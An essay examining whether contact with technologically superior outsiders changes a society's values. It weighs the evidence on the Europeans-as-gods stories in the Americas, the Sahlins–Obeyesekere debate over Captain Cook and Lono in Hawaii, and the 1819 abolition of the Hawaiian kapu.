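# How contact with far more advanced technology changes a society's values

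## The question, the terms and the problem of evidence

When a society meets another with far more powerful tools, it often changes in ways that have no obvious connection with tools. People drop old prohibitions, take up a new religion, stop deferring to their elders or rewrite their laws. Historians and anthropologists have studied such changes in Mexico after the Spanish landings of 1519, on Pacific islands, in Aboriginal Australia, in nineteenth-century Japan and elsewhere. They disagree about how much of the change the tools caused.

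In the best-known account, a visitor steps off a strange ship and the people on shore take him for a god. Scholars call this apotheosis, the treatment of a living or dead person as a god. The historian Nicholas Griffiths, in the *Introduction* (2024) to the book *Fallen From Heaven*, describes an enduring tradition that the peoples of the Americas and Hawaii saw the first Europeans this way. The tradition is strongest for Hernán Cortés in Mexico and Captain James Cook in Hawaii. It seemed to explain why whole peoples submitted, and Western historians of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries accepted it uncritically. Doubts grew from the 1950s and 1960s, when decolonization led historians to look at the indigenous side of these meetings. These doubts have had little effect on the popular picture, according to *Imagined Apotheoses*, a study of similar stories about English explorers.

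The story combines three claims: that people thought the visitor divine, that their values then changed, and that the visitor's technology was the cause. Any of these can be true without the others. Greek cities in Asia Minor offered Alexander the Great a divine cult in his lifetime, and Rome officially deified more than sixty people between the deaths of Julius Caesar and Constantine, almost half of them relatives of emperors. Advanced technology played no part in either case. A country can also regard its visitors as ordinary and rather threatening men and still remake its laws because of them, as Japan did.

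People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence, because AI systems may become far more capable than humans, and most people affected will have had no say in how they are introduced. Past contacts are the closest thing to a record of how societies respond to powerful technology they did not build, though AI may well affect a society differently than the arrival of foreigners did.

### Terms

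A technological gap is a large difference in what two societies can make or do. "Advanced" here describes only a society's tools, not its worth, morals or intelligence. The distinction matters because Europeans long judged people by their tools. Michael Adas, in *Machines as the Measure of Men*, traces how they came to treat technology as the main measure of human achievement in the industrial age. Columbus, writing home in 1493, had still separated technology from intelligence. He reported that the islanders thought he came from the heavens, but added that this was no sign of ignorance, since they were of "a very acute intelligence" and had never seen clothed people or such ships.

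Values are what people in a society hold to be good, sacred, forbidden or worth having. Institutions are the lasting rules and roles through which the society works, such as rank, marriage, law, worship and trade. The two usually support each other, but one can change without the other. A ruler can abolish a priesthood while households go on praying as before, so the fall of an institution is only limited evidence that anyone's values changed.

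### Six routes from contact to changed values

Contact can change values in at least six ways, and most real cases involve several at once.

- *Dependence on new goods.* Among the Yir Yoront of northern Australia, steel axes from a mission displaced the stone axes that older men had controlled, and the older men lost authority with them.
- *Seeing rules broken without punishment.* Foreign sailors in Hawaii ignored the kapu, the sacred prohibitions that upheld rank and kept men and women apart at meals, and no god struck them down.
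- *Prestige copying*, which means imitating successful people in general, including habits that have nothing to do with their success. The British historian Arnold Toynbee thought that the nation-state spread beyond the West largely for this reason.
- *A shift of power within the society.* In Peru, partisans of Huascar, the defeated rival of his brother Atahualpa for the Inca throne, helped the Spaniards against Atahualpa's allies.
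- *Force and teaching.* Spanish friars in Mexico pulled down temples and taught the sons of nobles in their own schools.
- *Deliberate reform.* Japan's leaders after 1868 adopted Western law and schooling so that their country could stay independent of Western powers.

Technology plays a different role in each of these cases. The axes were a direct cause, because changing the tool changed who had to ask whom to lend one. In Hawaii, almost any outsider who broke the rule and lived would have had some effect, and the ship mattered mainly because it brought outsiders. Huascar's partisans wanted an ally in a quarrel that began before the Spaniards landed, and steel and horses made the Spaniards a useful one. Whether technology was the cause therefore has no good answer until one knows how the change came about.

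### Two general theories

Toynbee offered a much more sweeping answer in his 1952 Reith Lectures, an annual BBC series, which he published the next year as *The World and the West*. He argued that peoples under attack from Western arms borrowed Western techniques to resist, hoping to keep out the rest of Western culture. But the deeper elements then followed "unavoidably", as a 1953 Kirkus review summarised the claim. Toynbee credited Gandhi with seeing how this works. Indians who wore machine-made cloth would in time want the machines, then leave the fields to work in the mills, and then pick up Western habits in their spare time.

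Toynbee thought that a culture enters a foreign society in parts. *Clashing Civilizations*, an E-International Relations essay comparing him with the political scientist Samuel Huntington, quotes his image from physics of a "culture-ray" that the society's resistance splits into strands. The technological strand gets through, while the religious one does not. A society can therefore admit a single strand at first, and the contested part of the theory is what happens next. Huntington took nearly the opposite view. He argued that non-Western societies acquired Western technology, including weapons, but stayed culturally distinct, and that some grew stronger in their own traditions as a result.

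An older criticism seems more damaging. The New Zealand Listener's *Colliding Civilisations* (1953) objected that a civilization is a vast and shifting collection of thoughts and actions, and that Toynbee's metaphors had turned it into a single entity. If the parts of a culture are not bound together in that way, there is no general reason why adopting one should bring in the others. The narrower claim that some techniques need particular institutions survives, and is easier to test. A steam navy needs engineers, who need schools, which need taxes, but it does not need a new religion. The weak word is "unavoidably", and a people that kept both the tools and its own worship for several generations would be strong evidence against it.

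Toynbee had a second explanation, which does not depend on technology bringing other changes with it. Countries took up the nation-state, he wrote, because Western political power had given Western institutions "an irrational yet irresistible prestige". Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White (2001) proposed a psychological explanation for this effect in *The evolution of prestige*. Humans learn most of what they know from other people, so, they argued, natural selection favoured learners who could identify and copy the most successful people around them. Copying works better at close range and over a long time, so learners also evolved a readiness to flatter and defer to the people they copied, in exchange for access to them. On this theory, a person has prestige when many others defer to them in this way.

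Learners tend to copy a successful person wholesale because they seldom know what caused the success. A young hunter who admires an older one cannot easily tell whether the game comes from the shape of the arrowheads, the hour of setting out or the prayer said beforehand, and copying everything takes less effort than finding out. Applied to a meeting between societies, this would explain why people might adopt a stranger's dress or religion along with the stranger's axe. But this extends a theory about how individuals choose whom to learn from, and people can also reject strangers who have better equipment. When Hernando de Soto's expedition reached Florida in 1539, the chief of Ocale had already heard about an earlier Spanish party. He had no respect for the newcomers despite their equipment, and called them "professional vagabonds" who lived by robbery and murder.

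Henrich and Gil-White's theory also separates prestige, which people confer freely, from dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it. Someone who kneels to an armed foreigner may admire him or fear him. A witness could easily mistake one for the other, particularly a witness who had come ashore with the foreigner.

### Mixed causes

Technology almost never arrived by itself. The ships that carried steel also carried infections and guns, and traders and missionaries followed with their own aims. If a people's religion collapses within a generation of their arrival, steel is one of several possible causes.

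Weapons alone do not explain the Spanish conquests in the Americas. In *The Tradition of the Apotheosis in Early Spanish America*, a chapter of the same book, Griffiths attributes the defeats in Mexico and Central America to European diseases, the Spaniards' piecemeal fighting of one people after another, divisions among those peoples, and especially the Indigenous allies who made up a considerable part of the Spanish campaigns. In the Andes, support from the Cañaris, Huancas and Chachapoyas was indispensable to the Spaniards. Weapons still mattered, since they helped make the Spaniards worth joining. But if weapons alone do not explain the conquest, they can hardly explain the conversions that followed.

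Disease is a particularly plausible alternative cause, because it can change values directly. An epidemic that kills the old also kills the people who know the rites and settle disputes, and it leaves survivors wondering why their gods let it happen. The most informative cases are those in which the causes were separated for a time, as when goods arrived before the foreigners did, or when a government bought the machines but kept the missionaries out.

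### One-sided records

Most accounts of first meetings come from the newcomers, or from people writing long afterwards. The story that Native Americans took Europeans for gods began with Columbus, and Griffiths's chapter shows how weak the evidence for it is. The earliest report, from two days after landfall in 1492, is tentative, saying only that the Spaniards "understood" the islanders to be asking whether they came from the heavens. Within weeks the journal records this belief as fact, although Columbus also wrote of one meeting that "they did not understand me nor I them". The original journal disappeared in the sixteenth century. The surviving version is in the handwriting of Bartolomé de Las Casas, a friar who admired Columbus, and about eighty per cent of it is paraphrase. Las Casas believed that the voyage was part of God's plan, which gave him a reason to interpret the islanders'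 words as recognition of the divine.

Spanish *cielo* means both "sky" and "heaven", and Columbus never wrote *dioses*, "gods". A better clue to what people meant comes from Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, who survived a failed expedition to Florida and spent eight years among the peoples of what is now the southern United States and northern Mexico, depending on them to stay alive. They told him that certain gourds, which had floated down rivers from somewhere unknown, came from the sky. Cabeza de Vaca explained that people there said this about anything whose origin they did not know, but the later editions of his book omitted that sentence. Near the Yaqui River, his party met a man wearing a sword-belt buckle on his neckpiece. One man said it came from bearded men who had come from the sky and killed people there with lances. That description fits dangerous strangers of unknown origin better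 than it fits gods.

Newcomers also had reasons to promote the story. Soto sent word to Quigaltum, a powerful chief near the Mississippi, that he was the son of the sun. Quigaltum replied that he would believe it if Soto dried up the river. When Soto died soon after, his successor told another chief that Soto had only gone to the sky for a few days. The chief ordered two young people killed to accompany the dead man, as custom required at a chief's funeral. But a chief whom the Spaniards had captured did call them sons of the sun and moon, in a message urging a neighbour not to resist. Griffiths reads such language as a product of defeat and, if so, it cannot also have caused the defeat.

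Historians who accept that much still differ over what people thought at first. James Axtell held that Indians initially saw the strangers as beneficent gods, then, as their awe wore off, as powerful spirits and finally as human enemies. Griffiths argues that people saw the intruders as "more-than-human" from the start, with considerable spiritual power, and dealt with them practically throughout, and that the choice between "god" and "man" was a European one. Griffiths's view fits Cabeza de Vaca's evidence better. But Tundama, a Muisca leader in what is now Colombia, told a conquistador that "we now know" the Spaniards were neither immortal nor descended from the sun, and the "now" suggests that some people had once wondered whether they were.

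The defiant speeches, including Tundama's, are open to doubt as well as the flattering ones, because they also reached print through European writers, who liked a noble enemy and may have improved the wording. Actions are better evidence, especially those that the person recording them would have preferred not to report. Spanish chroniclers had no motive to invent, for example, Alonso de Ojeda's failure at the first Spanish settlement on the South American mainland. He founded it early in the sixteenth century, and within three months a mutiny and attacks by the local people had driven him out.

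## Captain Cook in Hawaii, 1778–1779: was he taken for a god?

Captain James Cook's two ships anchored in Kealakekua Bay, on the west coast of the island of Hawaii, on 17 January 1779. About 10,000 people had gathered there. A priest took Cook ashore to a temple, where the crowd answered the prayers with a name that the British spelled "Erono" or "Orono". Four weeks later Hawaiians killed him on the shore of the same bay. Lono was one of their gods, and in the 1980s and 1990s anthropologists argued, often bitterly, over whether the people at the bay had thought Cook was Lono. The case is a good test of the popular story because more than a dozen of the British kept journals, which historians can check against one another.

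### The festival and the visit

Cook had first stopped at Kauai, towards the north-western end of the islands, in January 1778, on his way to look for a sea passage across the top of America. He returned on 26 November, arriving off Maui, where Kalaniopu'u, the king of the island of Hawaii, was fighting a war. On 2 December the ships crossed to Hawaii and spent the next six weeks sailing clockwise around it, trading with islanders who came out in canoes but not anchoring.

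This was the season of the Makahiki, the new-year festival of Lono, a god of fertility and rain. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins (1989) reconstructs the festival in *Captain Cook at Hawaii*. The season lasted about four months. At its height, priests carried Lono's image clockwise round the island for 23 days and collected offerings in each district. The image was a tall pole with a crosspiece hung with white bark cloth. While the god was travelling, nobody could make war or take a canoe to sea. Then the king came ashore, fended off spears that his own men threw, and so took the country back from Lono. For most of the rest of the year, the main royal temples served Ku, a god of war, to whom the king offered human sacrifices.

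At Kealakekua a warrior-priest called Koah came aboard, wrapped Cook in red cloth and gave him a small pig with a long recitation. James King, a lieutenant who was present, noticed that Hawaiians dressed their images in the same cloth. Ashore, men with wands walked ahead of Cook calling out Lono's name, and the people lay face down or ran away. In Hikiau temple Koah held a rotting pig out towards Cook, made another speech and dropped it. He prostrated himself before the image of Ku, kissed it and had Cook do the same, though King's wording leaves it unclear whether Cook prostrated himself or only kissed the image. Then Cook sat between two wooden images while Koah held out one of his arms and King the other. A procession brought a baked hog, breadfruit, sweet potatoes and coconuts. Its leader's prayers grew shorter until he was speaking two or three words at a time and the crowd was answering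 "Erono" (Lono). A priest rubbed Cook with chewed coconut. When Koah tried to feed him pork, Cook remembered that Koah had handled the rotting pig and could not swallow it, even after Koah chewed it for him as a courtesy.

Kalaniopu'u arrived on 25 January and gave Cook feather cloaks. Within days he and his chiefs were asking when the British would leave, and King thought they seemed pleased to hear that it would be soon. The ships sailed on 4 February, but a gale damaged the *Resolution*'s foremast, and they returned to the bay on 11 February to repair it. The welcome was much cooler, and some people jeered at Cook. There were thefts on the 13th, and then someone took one of the ships' boats. On the morning of the 14th, Cook landed to bring the king aboard as a hostage for its return, and the Hawaiians killed Cook in the fight that followed.

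### The calendar, the rite and the name

Sahlins argues that Hawaiians recognised Cook as one of the bodies in which the god Lono could appear. This claim is more careful than the popular version, because Sahlins does not think they were mistaken about who Cook was. Sahlins relies on several kinds of evidence, some rather stronger than others.

The first question is how Cook's visit lined up with the Hawaiian calendar. Hawaiian months followed the moon, and an eclipse on 4 January 1779 confirms the moon's phase, but nobody on board recorded which Hawaiian month it was. Sahlins finds two workable dates for Lono's procession, 14 November to 6 December or 14 December to 4 January. On either dating, Cook was off the islands during the procession. Sahlins prefers the later dates, largely because of the crew's records of trade. Some fifteen men kept notes on what the islanders sold them, and after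 26 November none mentions fish until 4 and 5 January, when canoes brought out albacore. The king and chiefs caught albacore in a special rite towards the end of the procession. The notes are good evidence because the sailors didn't know that the absence of fish meant anything, but a ban on fish that began on 14 December accounts for only about half of the gap. The king's behaviour also fits the later dating. He stayed away from the bay for eight days after Cook anchored, as the rules of purification would have required, and one witness wrote that he refused pork, which kings gave up for the season.

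In other places the fit is loose, and Sahlins himself says that Cook's course does not match the god's day by day. The British saw Makahiki images at a boxing match on 1 February, when by the usual calendar the priests should already have put them away. Sahlins suggests that the Hawaiians brought them out to mark Cook's departure. He also allows that they may have added a month or changed the order of the rites to suit the ships. This evidence makes it very likely that the festival season was on, but it cannot show that people watching from the beach thought of Cook's voyage as the god's procession, because an argument that allows so many adjustments would fit a range of voyages.

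The temple ceremony is stronger evidence that Hawaiians received Cook as Lono. Two Hawaiians who had seen the Makahiki later described a rite called *hanaipu*, the feeding of the god. The chief of each place fed the man who carried Lono's image, the chief's people provided chewed coconut to anoint the image, and the two parties called greetings to Lono back and forth. At the temple, Cook's arms were held out, giving him the shape of the image. The anthropologist Valeri (1994), who disagrees with Sahlins on other points, accepts that *hanaipu* is the only known Hawaiian rite that this part of the ceremony resembles.

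The name also seems to have been in use before the priests at Kealakekua met Cook. Thomas Edgar, master of the *Discovery*, wrote that on 30 November, off Maui, a man in a red feather cloak came out to the ship and asked for "our Arrona or Chief". (The "O" or "A" is a particle that Hawaiian puts before proper names.) Cook was on the other ship, the *Resolution*. Edgar took the word to mean a chief, which fits either side of the later argument.

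After Cook's death, two priests defied the chiefs to smuggle part of his body out to the ships, and one of them wept over it. They asked when "the Erono" (Lono) would return, and others later asked what he would do to them when he did. King recorded this, and two shipmates, James Trevenen and the surgeon David Samwell, support his account. William Bligh, later of the *Bounty*, denied it, but he hated King. These questions are the hardest evidence from 1779 to explain if Lono was only a courtesy title.

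### A story made up later?

The Copenhagen anthropologists Steen Bergendorff, Ulla Hasager and Peter Henriques argued in *Mythopraxis and History* (1988) that the great festival did not exist in 1779 and that Hawaiians did not then take Cook for a god. They traced both ideas to Hawaiian students at Lahainaluna, an American mission school, who wrote in the late 1830s under the supervision of the missionary Sheldon Dibble. They thought the story suited a new class of chiefs who lived off European trade and wanted a sacred origin for it.

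Sahlins wrote his 1989 article in reply. He pointed out that both supposed authors had reasons to want the opposite. American missionaries had been quarrelling with British residents since 1820 and would hardly have put a divine Englishman at the root of Hawaiian kingship. The leading chiefs had themselves helped to overthrow the old religion in 1819. Arguments from motive are seldom decisive, though, and the documents do more of the work. Sahlins lists 34 visitors who wrote about the islands between 1786 and 1819, and several of them flatly contradict the late date:

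- In January 1788 the fur trader James Colnett drew in his journal a Makahiki image that a priest had brought out to his ship.
- Colnett was back in 1791. Hawaiians told him that they had suffered constant war and new sicknesses since they killed Cook, and that Cook had caused two recent volcanic eruptions. They asked whether he would ever come back and how long he would be angry with them.
- Peter Puget, an officer on George Vancouver's expedition, learned in 1793 that Cook's remains lay in a temple at Kealakekua.
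- Joshua Dimsdell, who lived on the island from 1792, wrote that people sacrificed to Cook at several temples and hoped he would return and forgive them.
- In 1806 William Mariner heard from a long-time resident that priests carried the bones in a yearly procession.

Borofsky (1997), reviewing the dispute in *Cook, Lono, Obeyesekere, and Sahlins*, concludes that this documentation largely refuted the Copenhagen argument, and it is hard to disagree. Many retellings also say the Hawaiians were waiting for a Lono who had sailed away long ago and promised to return, but this element may be a later addition. The version Sahlins cites comes from a French visitor in 1819, forty years after Cook. The Hawaiian artist Herb Kawainui Kane, commenting on Borofsky's article, adds that in the fullest Hawaiian version this Lono was a king who went mad after murdering his wife, sailed off, recovered and came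 home to rule again. In that version he had already returned, so nobody in 1779 was waiting for him. The god did come back every year in the festival, but a prophecy of return is different and invites the same suspicion as the Mexican story of Quetzalcoatl.

This evidence is also limited because all of Sahlins's witnesses from 1786 onwards spoke about Cook after he had died, and Hawaiians made gods of dead chiefs. Their accounts may therefore not show how Hawaiians saw him while he was alive.

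### A chief named after a god

Gananath Obeyesekere, a Sri Lankan anthropologist at Princeton, built a different account on that fact in *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook* (1992). *On the Practical, Pragmatic, and Political Interpretations of a Death* (Hanlon, 1994) summarizes it. In this account, Hawaiians called Cook Lono because he arrived during Lono's festival. At Hikiau he submitted to Ku and became a chief, which suited Kalaniopu'u, who wanted his help against Maui. After Cook died, Hawaiians treated his bones like those of any high chief, and they asked about his return because they feared an angry ghost. Europeans, he argues, were the ones who made the living Cook a god, following the story told about Cortés. The story flattered an empire, and missionaries later used it as proof of how corrupt the old religion had been.

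Obeyesekere's larger complaint was that scholars deny "natives" the practical good sense they assume in themselves. The British arrived hungry and dirty, spoke no Hawaiian and did not know how to behave. He found it incredible that anyone could have taken one of them for a god.

Obeyesekere (1994), in *How to Write a Cook Book*, a reply to his reviewers, makes some points that are hard to reconcile with Sahlins's account. No journal from the first visit, to Kauai, records the name Lono. At Hikiau the priests also fed and anointed King and another officer, and nobody argues that Hawaiians took those two for Lono. His best point concerns a living Hawaiian priest, Omiah, whom people also called Lono. King wrote that they honoured Omiah "almost to adoration", and commoners prostrated themselves before him as they did before Cook. If a local man could receive both the name and the prostrations,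 neither is enough to prove that people thought Cook was the god. But people may also have seen something of the god in Omiah, in which case his example does not support Obeyesekere's argument.

The war with Maui is a weaker part of the theory, because no record survives of Kalaniopu'u asking Cook to join it. Obeyesekere reasonably expects that he wanted Cook's help, since Polynesian chiefs often asked European captains to join their wars. Valeri thinks that if the king had asked, the other officers would have written it down, as they did elsewhere.

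The idea of a purely European myth also doesn't fit Cook's own voyages very well. Borofsky accepts that Renaissance explorers often claimed that people took them for gods, but he finds no convincing example from the Pacific in Cook's time apart from Hawaii. If the British brought the story with them, they should have told it about Tahiti and Tonga too. Obeyesekere answered that people both prostrated themselves before Cook and called him Lono only in Hawaii. That seems to concede a good deal, because it means the story began with something Hawaiians did. People on Kauai had prostrated themselves before Cook in 1778, but no one on board wrote that the islanders thought him a god.

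Some of Obeyesekere's evidence is also inaccurate. Borofsky found many misquotations and mistakes in his book. Hanlon repeats the book's claim that only two of the voyage's journals describe Hawaiians as seeing Cook as more than a man. But Samwell wrote that the priests had given Cook the title of Orono, a character they regarded "as partaking something of divinity". That passage shows the count is wrong, though it doesn't settle what the title meant, because Samwell used much the same phrase about Omiah.

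### What an akua was

Both sides had been asking whether Cook was a god or a chief, but the Hawaiian word *akua*, usually translated as "god", does not make that distinction. Kane defined an akua as "a being of nature, one of immense power", which could be an invisible spirit or a living person. Polynesians in 1778 had no separate realm of the supernatural. Kane concluded that they could not have seen Cook as a god in the English sense, and that the name they gave him was a chiefly title. He compared it to the papacy, saying that some Catholics may see the pope as a manifestation of Christ, but none thinks that the pope is Christ.

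Valeri started from a similar observation but reached a conclusion closer to Sahlins's. He argued that Hawaiians believed in a real connection between a name and what it named. A man named Lono shared in the god's properties, so in some respects and on some occasions he was Lono. The line between an akua and a *kanaka*, a human being, was relative, and high chiefs were already partly divine. "Lono the chief" and "Lono the god" were therefore compatible descriptions of one man, and conflict only for someone who thinks, as Christians do, that God is wholly separate from the world.

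Valeri argued that Hawaiian gods were always hungry and could die if people stopped feeding them, and that custom even required people to mock them during the Makahiki. If he is right, Hawaiians could have seen a starving, jeered-at Cook as a god, which weakens much of Obeyesekere's case that they did not. Obeyesekere objected, with some justice, that no evidence could count against this argument, because if the British had looked well fed, Valeri could have found some well-fed gods. He also complained that Valeri took the "rules" of Hawaiian thought from texts written during and after the reign of Kamehameha, the king who later united the islands and reorganised their religion. Both objections limit how much anyone can claim about Hawaiian beliefs in 1779, but the choice between god and man still looks as foreign in Hawaii as Griffiths found it to be in the Americas.

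Valeri's reading of the ceremony at Hikiau is perhaps the most useful result of the quarrel. The first half resembled the king's sacrifice to Ku and the second half was Lono's *hanaipu*, but no known ceremony combined them. He infers that the priests made up the ceremony for the occasion, to fix a powerful stranger who might turn out to be a conqueror in the peaceable identity of Lono while they had the chance. Obeyesekere also thought the priests improvised the rite to deal with an unexpected visitor, and he and Valeri mainly disagreed about what it made Cook into.

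### Who called him Lono, and what it was worth

Hawaiians did not all treat Cook alike. Commoners lay face down before him ashore, but chiefs did not. Obeyesekere notes that on board Cook's ship, even commoners did not. The priests of Lono sent the British food without asking for payment, and one of them walked ahead of Cook to announce him. Lieutenant King found the warrior chiefs, unlike the priests, "sufficiently attentive to their own interests". Kalaniopu'u exchanged gifts with Cook more or less as an equal.

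Borofsky builds his own account on this division. Lono's priests were the people with the authority to say what was Lono, and they had the most influence during Lono's festival. When the ships came back on 11 February, the festival season was over, and Hawaiians again had to settle Cook's standing among themselves. Borofsky suggests that the British had only a minor part in these Hawaiian affairs. He infers this from behaviour, since no one recorded what priests and chiefs said to each other. But his account explains the change of mood without supposing that all Hawaiians changed their beliefs between January and February.

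Sahlins gives ordinary people a larger part. Crowds were celebrating off Maui and along the coast of Hawaii before any priest at Kealakekua had met Cook, and he reads their joy as a welcome for Lono. The crowds were certainly real, but we can't tell from the journals whether they were cheering a god, a festival or a ship full of strange goods. When the crew of the *Discovery* turned away women who had climbed the ship's side off Maui, the women swore heartily at the sailors.

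Sahlins's account of the killing is harder to accept. In earlier work he had called Cook's death no accident, "structurally speaking", because Cook, as Lono, came back out of season and upset the ritual order in which the king defeats the god. Obeyesekere pointed to offences that anyone could understand. The British had buried a seaman in sacred ground at the temple and removed its fence and images. These offences probably explain some of the ill feeling, but Cook had also gone ashore to seize the king, which would provoke violence in most countries regardless of what people believed about him.

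Being called Lono had brought Cook food, ceremony and the respect of one group of priests. It did not stop people from taking his boat or make the chiefs want him to stay. This would have been true even if every Hawaiian had been sure he was Lono, because Lono did not rule the island. Each year the god came, took his offerings and gave the country back to the king after 23 days, and the priests took his image apart until the next season. The Hawaiians had put Cook into one of their own categories, and its rules applied to him too.

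### Kamehameha and the bones

Cook's standing in Hawaii rose after his death. Kamehameha took the throne by killing Kalaniopu'u's heir, and with it he gained the old king's relics, including Cook's supposed bones. Sahlins reads this as ordinary Hawaiian statecraft, in which a victor took over his predecessors' remains and, with them, their powers. The bones may not have been Cook's. The British believed in 1779 that they had recovered nearly all of his skeleton and sunk it in the bay, yet Dimsdell saw about two-thirds of a skeleton in Kamehameha's keeping. Whose bones they were makes little difference to the question of what Hawaiians believed.

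Kamehameha honoured Cook and traded peacefully with European ships, while rival chiefs on Maui and Oahu were often hostile to them. He called the king of England his brother and flew the British flag, and many Hawaiians began calling themselves "men of Britain". The cult of Cook's remains lasted until the old religion ended in 1819. For decades it had supported a Hawaiian king and festival, so Cook's arrival came closer to strengthening the Hawaiians' faith than to destroying it.

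The season and the priests seem to explain this better than the ships and guns, which explain little of it. The same two ships had called at Kauai with the same guns a year earlier, and no one aboard recorded the name Lono there, though the comparison is imperfect because the British understood even less of the language then. Foreign goods mattered more in the long run, and their effect on the Makahiki was visible by 1794. The festival's rules obliged Kamehameha to stay in the district of Hilo, where he had begun it. Vancouver wanted the better supplies at Kealakekua and threatened to take his trade to the king of Maui, so Kamehameha broke the rule and went with him. A few weeks later, Kamehameha shortened the ban on going to sea before the bonito season from the usual ten days to four for men and five for women, apparently, Sahlins thinks, to avoid discouraging trade with the British.

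## Hawaii, 1819: rulers abolish their own sacred law

Kamehameha was willing to bend the rules of the Makahiki for trade, but he upheld the kapu and executed people who broke it until he died on 8 May 1819. By the end of the year, his son, two of his widows and his high priest had abolished the best-known rule in the system, burned temples and defeated the chiefs who fought for the old gods. No missionaries had landed by then. The first party from New England left Boston on 23 October, while the new king was still undecided, and arrived the following spring.

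Hawaii's rulers ended the state religion in 1819, even though they owed their rank to it and had no replacement ready. Elsewhere, conquerors and preachers have ended many religions.

### How the kapu worked

*Kapu*, the Hawaiian form of the word that English borrowed as "taboo", means both sacred and forbidden. *The Dread Taboo, Human Sacrifice, and Pearl Harbor* (Herman, 1996) distinguishes the kapu of the chiefs from the kapu of the gods. The chiefs' kapu protected people who traced their descent from gods, and a commoner could die for letting his shadow fall on one of them. Someone who broke a god's kapu could be sacrificed.

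The ban on men and women eating together was one of the gods' kapu. A husband cooked his own food and his wife's in separate ovens, and they ate in separate houses. Women could not eat pork, bananas, coconuts, turtle or certain fish, on pain of death. Rhodes and Greene, in *A Cultural History of Three Traditional Hawaiian Sites*, a history for the US National Park Service, explain that such foods were either considered forms of the male gods or offered to them.

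Samuel Kamakau, a Hawaiian historian who wrote for Hawaiian-language newspapers in the 1860s, explained why a government could depend on a rule about pork. His explanation, which Young (2019) reprints in *Abolition of the Kapu*, was that people kept the ban "not because they would die by eating tabu things" but to separate what belonged to the gods from what everyone could use. In his account, the ruler maintained that boundary and the gods protected him in return. A ruler who let people eat freely would soon lose his lands. The Punahou Bulletin's *Ending the Kapu* quotes the modern historian Lilikalā Kame'eleihiwa, who similarly says that a king who did not uphold the eating ban "had not long to rule".

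Priests also had power over the ruler. They read the omens, and when rivals fought over a dead king's lands, the priests' judgement about whom the gods favoured mattered a great deal.

The ban also lapsed from time to time. When a well-loved ruler died, women went into the temples and ate pork and bananas, and for some days nobody punished them. Death had polluted the place, so the heir stayed away until the priests had cleaned and hidden the dead king's bones. He then returned and reimposed the kapu. In 1819 the lapse began as usual, but the heir did not end it.

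### May to December 1819

Kamehameha left the kingdom to his son Liholiho, who was about 21, and the war god, Ku-ka'ili-moku, to his nephew Kekuaokalani. Kalaniopu'u had divided his own inheritance the same way a generation earlier. His nephew Kamehameha received the god and later took the kingdom as well.

When Liholiho returned to Kailua in May, Ka'ahumanu, his father's favourite wife, met him in front of the assembled chiefs and told him that the two of them were to rule together. Accounts differ on whether Kamehameha had arranged this or she announced it on her own authority. She added that her own people meant to cook husbands' and wives' food in one oven and to eat pork, bananas and coconuts. At this stage she was asking for tolerance, and in the version of her speech that Images of Old Hawaiʻi gives, she said that those who wanted to keep Kamehameha's laws could do so.

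Liholiho's mother, Keōpūolani, then put her hand to her mouth as a sign for free eating. She was the highest-ranking person in the islands, so sacred that even Kamehameha had to take off his loincloth in her presence. That afternoon she ate with her younger son, Kauikeaouli, who was about five. Kamakau thought this settled the matter, because people of lower rank could hardly object once she had given up a kapu that existed for her benefit.

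Accounts of what Liholiho did next conflict. Kamakau says that he ate women's food on his first night back. In most other versions he said nothing, refused to eat with his mother and went to Kawaihae, further up the coast, for months. Both could be true if he ate the food in private but was not yet willing to do so in public. Scaletta, in *Creative Performance and Social Change*, reconstructs the months that followed. The king tried to consecrate two temples, but drunkenness and disorder spoiled both ceremonies. At a council in August the chiefs demanded land, the expulsion of foreigners and a share in the sandalwood trade, which Kamehameha had kept for himself. Of these, they got only the share in the sandalwood trade. Ka'ahumanu kept sending for the king, and in November his mother ordered him to come.

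Liholiho spent two days drinking at sea on the way to Kailua. His hosts there had set out one table for men and one for women, and the guests included several foreigners. Liholiho hesitated, then sat down with the women and ate. He ordered the temples and images destroyed, and the high priest, Hewahewa, is said to have lit the first fire himself. Later writers added stirring speeches to the scene. Francisco Marin, a Spaniard who lived on Oahu, noted briefly in his journal for 7 November that "all the women ate pork" and that people had "burnt all the churches on the island". His note is better evidence than the speeches because he wrote it at the time and apparently did not think it very important.

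Kekuaokalani demanded that the king withdraw his orders, dismiss Ka'ahumanu and her cousin Kalanimoku, the chief minister, and allow people to rebuild the temples. Priests, courtiers and many middle-ranking chiefs joined him, along with some commoners. The two sides fought at Kuamo'o, south of Kailua, around the end of the year. Kalanimoku led the king's better-armed troops on land and Ka'ahumanu directed the force at sea. Kekuaokalani was killed, and one missionary report put the dead at about a hundred. Liholiho pardoned the survivors. His forces also put down smaller risings at Waimea and one or two other places, according to the later king Kalākaua, whom Young quotes.

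### Had people stopped believing?

Kamakau wrote that "God alone knows what brought about this abolition." The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber attributed it to "cultural fatigue", meaning that people had tired of rules that had grown elaborate and burdensome. By 1819 commoners did carry heavy burdens, since they owed taxes, military service and labour as well as obedience to the kapu. But the old religion still had many defenders, which counts against Kroeber's explanation. Kamakau says that few chiefs favoured free eating and that many chiefs and commoners wanted the ban back, including some who had already broken it. John Papa 'Ī'ī, who later wrote *Fragments of Hawaiian History*, was an attendant of King Liholiho at the time. He recalled weeping aloud in front of the king and warning him that god would be angry. 'Ī'ī began studying with the missionaries the next year, so he had little reason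 to invent an attachment to the old gods.

A more common explanation is that foreigners had shown Hawaiians that the kapu had no power. From Cook's time onward, Hawaiians watched sailors eat with women and come to no harm. In his history of the queen, *Moʻolelo of Elizabeta Kaʻahumanu*, Kamakau writes that a British doctor whom Hawaiians called Naea ate with Kamehameha, and also with Ka'ahumanu and Keōpūolani, and taught that idols were only wood. Kamakau thought this was how the two women came to understand that free eating was right.

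Seeing foreigners go unharmed probably influenced the women themselves, but it is a weaker explanation for the whole country. The anthropologist Malcolm Webb doubted that it troubled Hawaiians much, because foreigners stood outside the genealogies and ceremonies that gave the kapu its force. And if Kamakau was right that nobody kept the ban for fear of dropping dead, a healthy sailor disproved nothing. Hawaiians who broke the rules in secret and got away with it were better evidence against the gods. Women also ate forbidden food openly after a royal death and lived, but Hawaiians had seen that for generations and had always gone back to the kapu afterwards. They had also been seeing foreigners for forty years by 1819, and none of this explains why the system fell that November.

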